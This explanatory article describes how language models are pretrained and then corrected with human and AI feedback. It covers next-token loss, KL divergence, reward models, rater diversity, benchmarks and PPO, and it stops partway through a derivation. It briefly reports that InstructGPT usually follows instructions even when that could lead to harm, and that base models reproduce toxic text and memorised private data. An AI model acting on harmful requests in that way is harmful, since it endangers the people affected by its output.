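# Correcting Pretrained Language Models with Human Feedback, Compared with Correcting Their Training Data

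## What does a language model learn in pretraining, and why does it need correcting?

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, much of it from the web, without any human ratings. The result is called the base model. Developers then use all later training, called post-training, to turn this program that continues text into one that behaves as they want.

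In the best-known method of post-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's outputs, and further training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. Developers can also change the pretraining corpus by removing, rewriting or labelling documents, or by adding better ones. Which approach helps more depends on what the model learns in pretraining.

### Next-token prediction

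A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of DEEPSEEK, which a model receives as D, EEP, SEE and K. They suggest this is one reason some models have miscounted its letters.

Take the sentence "The moon is cold" and suppose that each word is one token. At each position the model gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the training loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Say those probabilities are 0.1 for "The", 0.01 for "moon", 0.2 for "is" and 0.02 for "cold" (the numbers are only for illustration). Their product, 0.000004, is the probability of the whole sentence. Such products become unmanageably small for a long document,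 so the loss uses logarithms. The negative natural logarithms of the four probabilities are 2.30, 4.61, 1.61 and 3.91, which add up to 12.43, or about 3.11 per token. Training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numerical weights) a little so that this sum falls. If the probability of "cold" rises from 0.02 to 0.04, the loss on the sentence falls by 0.69. For a text of N tokens the formula is

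$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1})$$

where the last term is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to token j after the tokens before it. Minimising this loss amounts to maximising the likelihood of the corpus, hence the name maximum likelihood. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, call it the dominant approach to both pretraining and fine-tuning.

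The formula has no term for truth, manners or usefulness. If the document had contained "The moon is hollow", the same arithmetic would have raised the probability of "hollow".

Suppose "the moon is" is followed by "cold" 90 times in a corpus and by "hollow" 10 times. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.325 on that token. A more truthful model, at 0.99 and 0.01, has an average loss of 0.470, so training would pull it back towards the error rate of the corpus. Real predictions also depend on the preceding text, so a base model imitates the part of the corpus that resembles that text. It may give "hollow" a high probability on a page that resembles a conspiracy forum and a very low one in an encyclopaedia entry.

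### KL divergence

The gap between those two losses, about 0.14, is an instance of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it, one asks of each outcome how much likelier the distribution p makes it than the distribution q does, takes the logarithm of that ratio, and averages over outcomes drawn from p:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

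With the corpus as p and the more truthful model as q, this gives 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01), or −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The expected pretraining loss is the KL divergence of the model from the corpus plus a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself (0.325 nats here). Training cannot lower the floor, so it can reduce the expected loss only by making the model match the corpus more closely.

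The measure is not symmetric. Suppose a developer corrects the corpus-like model from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.99 and 0.01. Averaging over the corrected model's outputs gives 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.1), which is 0.071 nats. RLHF uses the divergence in this direction to track how far training has moved a model from its starting point.

### Errors that no document contains

Kalai and colleagues accept that base models replicate factual errors from their training data, but they also prove that the models would make errors even if the data contained none.

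Their argument relates the errors a base model makes in writing to the mistakes it makes in sorting valid statements from errors. In the sorting task, half the statements are valid ones from the corpus and half are plausible errors, and the model accepts every string whose probability exceeds a certain threshold. The share of errors in the model's own writing is at least about twice the share of mistakes in the sorting task, minus two terms that are small in the cases of interest. Birthdays are the clearest example because no pattern connects a person with a date, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. If a birthday occurs only once in the corpus, perhaps in an obituary, the model has very little evidence for it. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the corpus occur exactly once, a base model should be expected to invent an answer for at least a fifth of them.

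The birthday result simplifies by assuming that the facts have no pattern and that each can be written in only one way. The proof also does not cover every possible program. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but it fits the corpus badly, so minimising the pretraining loss does not lead to it. Cleaning the corpus therefore cannot fully remedy this sort of falsehood.

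### Three kinds of fault

The faults that do trace back to imitation call for different repairs, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

The most obvious problem is that a model reproduces the kinds of bad text its corpus contains. Korbak and colleagues note that a model prompted with low-quality code is likely to produce more of it, even if the user wants something better. Making the model more capable does not fix this, because poor code tends to follow poor code, and a better predictor will capture that pattern more faithfully.

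In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) made the standard early measurement of offensive language from base models. They took sentences from a public corpus of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored them with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. They drew 25,000 sentences from each of four score ranges and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Then they had five base models (GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of a model called CTRL) each write 25 continuations of every prompt, up to 20 tokens long.

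Over 25 attempts per prompt, toxic prompts (those with a score above 0.5) led to at least one toxic continuation in 82 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the model. For harmless prompts, the figure was 44 to 60 percent, with GPT-3 at 50 percent. The rate for a single continuation can be much lower. If the chance were the same for every harmless prompt, about 2.7 percent per continuation would be enough to produce GPT-3's result. The classifier is also imprecise. When the researchers judged 100 of GPT-2's outputs by hand, they agreed with it 80 percent of the time, and earlier work had found that such detectors overrate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities or uses African American English.

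The link to the corpus is still fairly convincing. The same classifier rated 4.3 percent of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus as toxic, even though its developer, OpenAI, had already blocked a list of offensive Reddit communities. CTRL offers a further clue because its training text was labelled by source. With the Wikipedia label and no prompt, its output was markedly less toxic than the other models' output. With a harmless prompt from the web, the Wikipedia label's advantage over the ordinary web label shrank, with figures of 44 percent for the Wikipedia label and 50 percent for the web label. Evidently, a prompt could bring out a tendency that the label had suppressed.

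A model can also learn information that it should not have, even if the text it learned from may be accurate. Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word, and Korbak and colleagues cite email addresses and social security numbers as cases where this endangers the privacy of living people. Working instructions for a weapon would be another example of information a model should not have. Changing the model's tone does not fix this problem, because people may still be able to extract the information. It is therefore important to know whether a correction has deleted the knowledge or only made the model less likely to output it unprompted.

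A pretrained model can also fail when there is no bad text involved, because it continues the document when the user wants an answer. Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might write similar phrases instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives two more examples. GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, and it replied with three more story assignments. It answered a question about the purpose of a list in some computer code with four multiple-choice options. The researchers chose these two prompts to illustrate the behavior, and they note that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time.

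OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) partly attributes such behaviour to the training objective, which was to predict the next word of internet text rather than to carry out a user's task safely. A page that opens with one writing exercise may well continue with another, so a model that responds to an exercise by writing a second one has predicted the text well but hasn't helped the user. Adding documents in which questions are answered might help, but deleting documents would not.

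### Where a developer can intervene

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of making an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute pretrained the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, on about 5.5 trillion tokens. A developer can filter, label, rewrite or supplement the pretraining corpus before the model has learned anything from it.

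Midtraining follows, with 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected material on code, mathematics and general knowledge. The model then trains on another 100 billion tokens to get it used to long documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) says the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. The boundary with post-training is not clear-cut in practice, as the Olmo team deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in midtraining so that the base model had already seen assistant-style text before post-training began.

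In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the base model on example answers. The loss is the same next-token loss as in pretraining, so the model is still imitating, but it now imitates good replies. This directly addresses the base model's tendency to continue a request instead of answering it.

Ratings apply to outputs that a model has already produced, so a rater can mark down a bad answer as well as approve a good one, whereas a corpus of examples only supplies text to copy. Human raters are no longer the only source of this feedback. After supervised fine-tuning, the Olmo 3 recipe trains the model on contrasting pairs of answers, then uses reinforcement learning that relies largely on rewards a program can verify, as in mathematics and coding.

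Much of the appeal of correcting a model after pretraining is that it takes far less computation and time than pretraining again. Ouyang and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations per second. For a model of the same size, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2 percent of the computation used in the original training. Post-training took a larger share of the Olmo 3 schedule, about 9 of 56 days, though those are calendar days and include repeated runs to find good settings. A developer who found a serious fault in the corpus at the end of such a project and wanted to fix it at the source would have to repeat the other 47 days.

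### The origins of training on ratings

Rating-based correction began outside language, when Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari video games. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one, and the agent could learn from these choices without access to the game's score. The method suits tasks that people find hard to specify but easy to judge, including a good deal of writing. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues used it to train language models to continue text in a particular style, and in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used it for summaries.

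Ouyang and colleagues extended it to instructions of almost any kind. Their team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and ranked model outputs on about 33,000. The researchers fitted a separate model to those rankings and used it to provide the reward for reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts, all from users of OpenAI's programming interface. The contractors preferred the resulting InstructGPT models to GPT-3, and in January 2022 OpenAI announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default language models on that interface. The company said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product.

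## How are human ratings turned into a reward?

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer the model writes during training, and there are far too many for people to rate. Developers therefore have people judge a limited set of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has read. InstructGPT, from 2022, is still a useful example because Ouyang and colleagues described in detail who the raters were, what instructions they had and how their rankings became a number.

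### From a prompt to a ranking

Most of the prompts came from customers trying out early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. The researchers took no more than 200 prompts from any one user and removed personal information from the training prompts. Customers had rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so the contractors had to write the earliest prompts. Of the customer prompts in the comparison data, 46 percent were requests for a piece of writing and 12 percent were open questions. Over 96 percent of the whole dataset was in English.

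One illustrative prompt in the paper asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. For a prompt like this, a contractor saw four to nine answers, mostly from models that had so far received only supervised fine-tuning. The contractor scored each answer from 1 to 7 and noted specific faults, such as invented facts or harmful advice, then ranked all the answers from best to worst, with ties where answers seemed about equally good.

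A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. The 33,000 prompts would therefore have produced at least about 200,000 comparisons before the researchers discarded ties.

OpenAI gave the contractors written instructions on what to value. A helpful answer follows the user's intention and doesn't ramble. A truthful one avoids false or misleading statements, so an answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" should correct the premise, not just call the matter unclear. A harmless one causes no physical, psychological or social harm. These aims can conflict, and OpenAI had the contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluations. The reward model therefore learned from rankings that could favour a helpful answer to a harmful request, and the researchers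 acknowledge that InstructGPT usually follows an instruction even if that could lead to harm.

### Why raters compare answers

The researchers could have trained the reward model on the 1-to-7 scores the contractors were already giving, but people use a scale differently. A strict rater may give a 4 where a generous one gives a 6, and either rater's standards may shift over a working day. If the strict rater scores everything two points lower, the scores are misleading but the ranking is unaffected.

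Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) give another reason in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. A driver can tell which of two car suspensions is more comfortable without being able to write a formula for comfort. This is plausible, but they assume it without testing it.

Comparisons also lose information. When both answers are bad, one still wins, and a narrow win looks the same in the data as an overwhelming one. The reward model can infer the size of a difference only from how consistently raters choose one kind of answer over another. Some datasets still use single scores. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, originally provided the mean of five annotators' scores, and its developers later added the individual annotations.

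### The Bradley–Terry model

Calculating scores from raters' choices requires an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a positive strength s, and the odds that a rater prefers answer A to answer B are A's strength divided by B's. This means that odds multiply, so if raters favour A over B by 3 to 1 and B over C by 2 to 1, the model predicts that they will favour A over C by 6 to 1, or 86 percent of the time.

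A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so the reward r is the logarithm of the strength. Substituting e^r for s gives

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 predicts that raters will split evenly. A gap of 1 predicts that 73 percent will prefer A, and a gap of 3 predicts 95 percent.

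The predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a reward of 1.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all the rewards so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

The model can also misrepresent raters' preferences. If raters judge one pair on accuracy and the next on tone, they may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The model can't reproduce this cycle because it gives each answer a single score.

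### Training the reward model

Ouyang and colleagues started from a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and replaced its last layer, which outputs next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They used this reward model for InstructGPT models of every size, since training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice:

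$$L=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

Here w is the answer the rater preferred and l is the other one. Suppose the reward model scores answer A 1 point higher than answer B. If the rater also prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and training widens the gap. If the rater prefers B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient almost three times as large.

The loss discourages overconfidence. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer A, a gap of 1 has an average loss of 0.58. A gap of 3 has a lower loss on the 73 but a much higher loss on the other 27, for an average of 0.86. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the actual split.

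Suppose a contractor ranks four answers to the career prompt in the order A, B, C, D, and the reward model currently gives them illustrative scores of 1.2, 0.2, −0.3 and −2.0. The scores match the contractor's order, so the losses for all six pairs are fairly small, averaging 0.22. The loss is largest for B and C, whose scores are closest (0.47), and smallest for A and D, whose scores are furthest apart (0.04).

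Ouyang and colleagues processed all the comparisons from one prompt together. When they shuffled the comparisons into one pool instead, the same answer recurred in different pairs, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training comparisons at the expense of new ones. Once trained, the reward model can score a fifth answer to the career prompt that no contractor has seen, giving it 0.9, for example. Reinforcement learning is then used to raise this score, which serves as the reward.

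### What disagreement among raters implies

InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. Suppose that on every pair a rater has the same probability p of favouring the majority's answer. Two raters agree if both side with the majority or both side against it, so

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.726$$

which gives a p of about 0.84. Even a perfect reward model, one that always picked the majority's answer, would then match an individual rater only 84 percent of the time.

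Real pairs vary in difficulty, which can lower the limit on a reward model's accuracy. Suppose raters are unanimous on 45 percent of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two raters would still agree about 72.6 percent of the time, but now no reward model could predict an individual's choice more often than that. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by the raters they had learned from. That may be close to the best possible or well short of it, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

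Disagreement can also come from stable differences between people. If 60 percent of raters always want short answers and 40 percent always want long ones, the reward model learns a gap of 0.41 in favour of short answers. It would learn the same gap if every rater chose short answers 60 percent of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so one could rarely distinguish these two cases from its data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* recommends that developers release each annotator's choices, which would let a reward model predict a spread of judgements instead of a single number.

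To find out whether the reward model had merely learned the tastes of particular contractors, Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups, trained the model on ratings from four and tested it on the fifth. Its accuracy was 69.6 percent on the fifth group, less than three points lower than on the groups it was trained on. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence about people in general, because all five groups had passed the same screening test, which favoured candidates whose rankings agreed with the researchers'. OpenAI also hired some raters from the same suppliers without screening them, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training contractors did.

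### Whose preferences the reward model learns

InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, and about three-quarters were under 35. OpenAI's researchers and customers also influenced the ratings. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and OpenAI had admitted most of those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to have aligned the model with a specific group of people.

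In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues used American opinion surveys to build OpinionQA, a test of which social groups a language model's opinions resemble. In 2024 Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, a collection of preferences from 1,500 people across 75 countries. Its sample was broader than earlier ones but still skewed. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) notes that over 65 percent of PRISM's participants were white and more than 40 percent came from the United States or Britain.

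Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger and mostly not in English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares it with PRISM and with the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Not in English | Median comparisons per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data (2022) | 169,352 | 115 | 0% | Unknown |
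| PRISM (2024) | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1% | 19 |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 | 3,603 | 66% | 67 |

Community Alignment's annotators come from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt.

Recruiting more varied raters does not help if the answers they compare are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model only produces secular replies, raters who would prefer a religious one cannot express that preference in their comparisons.

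They surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries to test how common this is. Participants chose between answers written to reflect different values, and their choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, the models almost always favoured secular values over traditional ones and self-expression over security, a range that covered only 41 percent of the participants' preference scores. When four answers were sampled independently, which is the usual method, only 15 percent of sets included an answer reflecting traditional values. When the researchers asked one model to write four answers representing diverse values, 60 percent did. A model trained on these more varied sets could also be steered towards any of the values tested, which had mostly failed with the usual sets. An AI judge both labelled the data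 and scored the outcome, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction.

Raters also differ when they all see the same material. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports 27,375 ratings by 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. Models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently.

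The finished reward models also lean toward the opinions of some groups. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open reward models to score possible answers to opinion-survey questions, then compared the results with the views of 60 American groups. Some models matched the public much better than others, but the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Adding a prompt that described a target group did not overcome these leanings.

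Some of a reward model's leanings come from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave ten reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabularies. Reward models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively more weight to words about individual achievement and freedom. One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data, and the top answers were still variations of "Love" for Gemma and "Freedom" for Llama. The pretrained models' word probabilities showed the same difference. One-word answers are a narrow test, and the effect was of medium size, but the results show that a reward model used to correct a base model can itself carry over tendencies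 from pretraining.

### AI feedback

Human comparisons are slow and costly to collect. Zhang and colleagues paid their annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. A language model can make the comparisons instead. Bai and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this approach, constitutional AI, later in 2022. They gave a language model written principles and had it choose the less harmful of two answers, then trained a reward model on those choices. They still used human comparisons for helpfulness.

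This moves much of the human judgement from individual answers to the principles, which raises the question of who should write them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a process for gathering the public's views and using them in training. OpenAI has since collected input from over 1,000 people around the world and compared it with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI adopted some of the changes this suggested, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or because they weren't feasible.

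*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between people and language models. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of a series of contentious prompts. They also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. Language models removed unusable entries, leaving around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The researchers then used language models and human review to reduce these to about four compatible criteria per prompt. The shorter lists make scoring easier but, as the researchers acknowledge, favour the dominant views among the participants.

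In a follow-up with new answers, individual raters preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores agreed with the crowd's combined ranking about 75 percent of the time. Averaging removes much of the individual variation, so a crowd's ranking is easier to predict than one person's choice.

Some AI judges explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. CAMEL (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first picks the better of two answers. If the probabilities of its two possible verdicts are close, it writes a short reflection and decides again. It is prompted to eliminate unsafe answers first, then inaccurate ones, and to consider helpfulness last. InstructGPT's contractors had almost the opposite priorities when they labelled training data. People chose CAMEL's criteria, and it was rewarded during training for matching the preference labels in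 existing datasets.

Agarwal and colleagues go further in replacing raters. They took the answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries to a long-running survey of values and had language models use them to write roughly 500,000 comparisons, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The survey responses are the only human preferences in the data, so the quality of the data depends heavily on whether the language models interpreted them correctly. There is some evidence that they did. Using the generated comparisons, a simple classifier could identify which of five countries a respondent came from 78 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent using the original survey answers and 20 percent by chance.

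AI judges tend to agree with each other more than with people. In a check on 300 prompts, *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of around 80 percent or more between people and language models, and above 90 percent between different language models. The models may agree more because they learned the same habits from similar training data, not because they are more often right. If so, adding more AI judges would repeat an error instead of exposing it. Human labels are still needed as a check, and they can reveal uneven performance. When Zhang and colleagues tested their AI judge on 120 comparisons they had labelled by hand, it was right 86 percent of the time about secular and traditional values but only 78 percent about self-expression and security.

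### How accurate reward models are now

Benchmarks for reward models usually present pairs of answers with a known winner, so guessing would score 50 percent. Good reward models now score above 90 percent on RewardBench, an early and widely used benchmark, but scores are lower on harder tests. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a strong open reward model, scores 94.3 percent on RewardBench but only 63.6 percent on PPE, a set of human preferences, according to *WildReward* (2026). It also scores 42.1 percent on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can recognise the better answer despite distracting differences in length and style. That is worse than guessing, which suggests that these differences were leading it to choose the wrong answer.

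Reflection helps with some of this. Zhu and colleagues report that when CAMEL always reconsiders its verdict, its accuracy rises from 74.8 to 84.2 percent on RM-Bench and from 65.2 to 71.6 percent on JudgeBench, which tests factual and logical correctness. The gain is only 2.3 points on RewardBench, where there was less room to improve.

Accuracy also depends on the subject. *DualEval* (2026) compares a proprietary reward model with a public one on real users' prompts, excluding ties. The proprietary model agreed with the human preference on 87.5 percent of mathematics pairs and 74.2 percent of general pairs, while the public model agreed on 70.8 and 59.6 percent. The samples were small, with 120 mathematics pairs and 376 general pairs. The proprietary model's general figure is close to that of InstructGPT's reward models in 2022. A direct comparison is unreliable because the prompts and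 raters differed, but disagreement among humans limits both figures.

RewardBench 2 is meant to be harder than its predecessor, RewardBench. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), it has 1,865 test items, and in most of them the reward model must pick the best of four answers. A random guess on those items would be right only a quarter of the time. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) argues that such tests still rely on general standards of quality, so they cannot show whether a reward model serves users who want different things.

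High accuracy on fixed pairs also does not reliably predict how useful a reward model will be. Zhou and colleagues examined this in 2025 with RMB, a benchmark covering 49 real-world scenarios. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports that they found only a weak correlation between accuracy on pairs and the quality of the resulting alignment. A likely reason is that a benchmark uses answers collected in advance, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward model must also judge the new kinds of answer that the policy learns to write.

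## How does the reward change the model?

Developers use the reward model's scores to adjust the language model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. Researchers call the language model the policy at this stage and treat it as a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x.

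### The objective

Training that maximised only the average reward would do nothing to preserve the rest of what the model had learned. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, usually the SFT model:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

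The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, and β is the number of reward points subtracted per nat. If β is 0.1, moving 5 nats away improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than half a point.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from, so its scores become unreliable if the policy's answers differ too much from them. Second, the penalty preserves variety, since a policy that maximised reward alone could end up giving the same top-scoring answer every time.

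Developers usually need reinforcement learning here because an answer is a series of discrete token choices. Gradients can't pass through those choices from the score back to the model's parameters, so ordinary gradient descent doesn't work. Reinforcement learning instead uses sampled answers to estimate how to change the parameters to raise the score.

### One PPO update

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had tested on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The example below shows how one update works for the request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. Its scores and probabilities are illustrative, but the settings are the ones Ouyang and colleagues report.

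First, the policy writes an answer by sampling one token at a time, and the training program stores each token's probability. The reward model then gives the finished answer a score, such as 0.9.

The program then applies the KL penalty. For each token, it divides the policy's probability by the reference model's, takes the logarithm and subtracts β times the result from the reward. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the policy makes each about 10 percent more likely than the reference model does. The logarithms add up to about 10, so with β at 0.02 the penalty is about 0.2, and a reward of 0.9 falls to about 0.7. An answer that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model gets a small bonus instead. The KL divergence in the objective is the average, over the policy's answers, of each answer's summed logarithms.

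A reward of 0.7 might be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. PPO therefore trains another network, the value function, to predict how much reward is still to come, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. If the value function predicted 0.4 at the start and the reward is 0.7, the advantage is 0.3, and the answer was better than expected. The value function makes a new prediction after every token, which helps PPO assign credit to particular tokens. If the prediction jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 when the answer reaches its first concrete suggestion, the tokens at that point get more of the credit. InstructGPT's value function started as a copy of the reward model.

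Finally, the program changes the policy's parameters to make tokens with a positive advantage likelier and those with a negative advantage less likely. Large changes are risky because the advantages describe answers from the policy as it was a moment ago. PPO limits them by maximising, for each token,

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. InstructGPT used an ε of 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, the objective stops rewarding further increases at 0.12. If its advantage is negative, the objective stops rewarding further decreases at 0.08. The minimum makes the limit one-sided. If an earlier step has mistakenly pushed a good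 token down to 0.05, the unclipped term applies, and training can raise it again.

InstructGPT's training program collected 512 answers at a time, divided them into eight batches and took one step on each. It then sampled new answers from the updated policy. The full run used 256,000 answers, or 500 rounds. Clipping limits how far the policy moves within a round, while the KL penalty discourages drift from the reference model over the whole run.

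Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with an ε of 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no limit on how much the policy could change, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. The policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units, so these results are only indirect evidence about language models.

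PPO's main drawback is its complexity. Developers have to run a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value function together, and the policy must keep generating new answers throughout training.

### InstructGPT's pretraining term

When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 this way, it got worse at some tasks that their customers' prompts rarely covered. Its scores fell on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation; and on French-to-English translation. They call such a loss an alignment tax and worried that it would encourage people to use more capable models that lacked this training.

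Their remedy was to mix some pretraining back in. The resulting method, PPO-ptx, adds a term to the objective:

$$J_{\mathrm{ptx}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The new term is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, so maximising it keeps the policy good at predicting ordinary text. For each answer the policy wrote, training also used eight random passages from GPT-3's pretraining data. The researchers set γ, the weight on this term, to 27.8. They use "InstructGPT" to mean the PPO-ptx models unless they say otherwise.

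PPO-ptx reduced the drops in performance on all the affected tests and surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, translation and a newer version of SQuAD. Adding the pretraining term barely changed how often raters preferred the model's answers.

Increasing β, a simpler fix, lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores. Measuring the KL divergence from GPT-3 instead of the fine-tuned model gave similar results. The penalty probably did little to preserve the skills that SQuAD tests because it applies only to answers the policy writes during training, and questions about a supplied text made up under 3 percent of the customer prompts in the comparison data.

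The added term trains the policy to predict the original corpus, including its faults, which is a drawback in a method meant to correct pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that developers could filter the text used for this training.

### The policy that maximises the objective

PPO improves the policy step by step, but it is possible to work out which policy would be best. Define a new distribution by multiplying each answer's probability under the reference model by an exponential of its reward:

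$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model:

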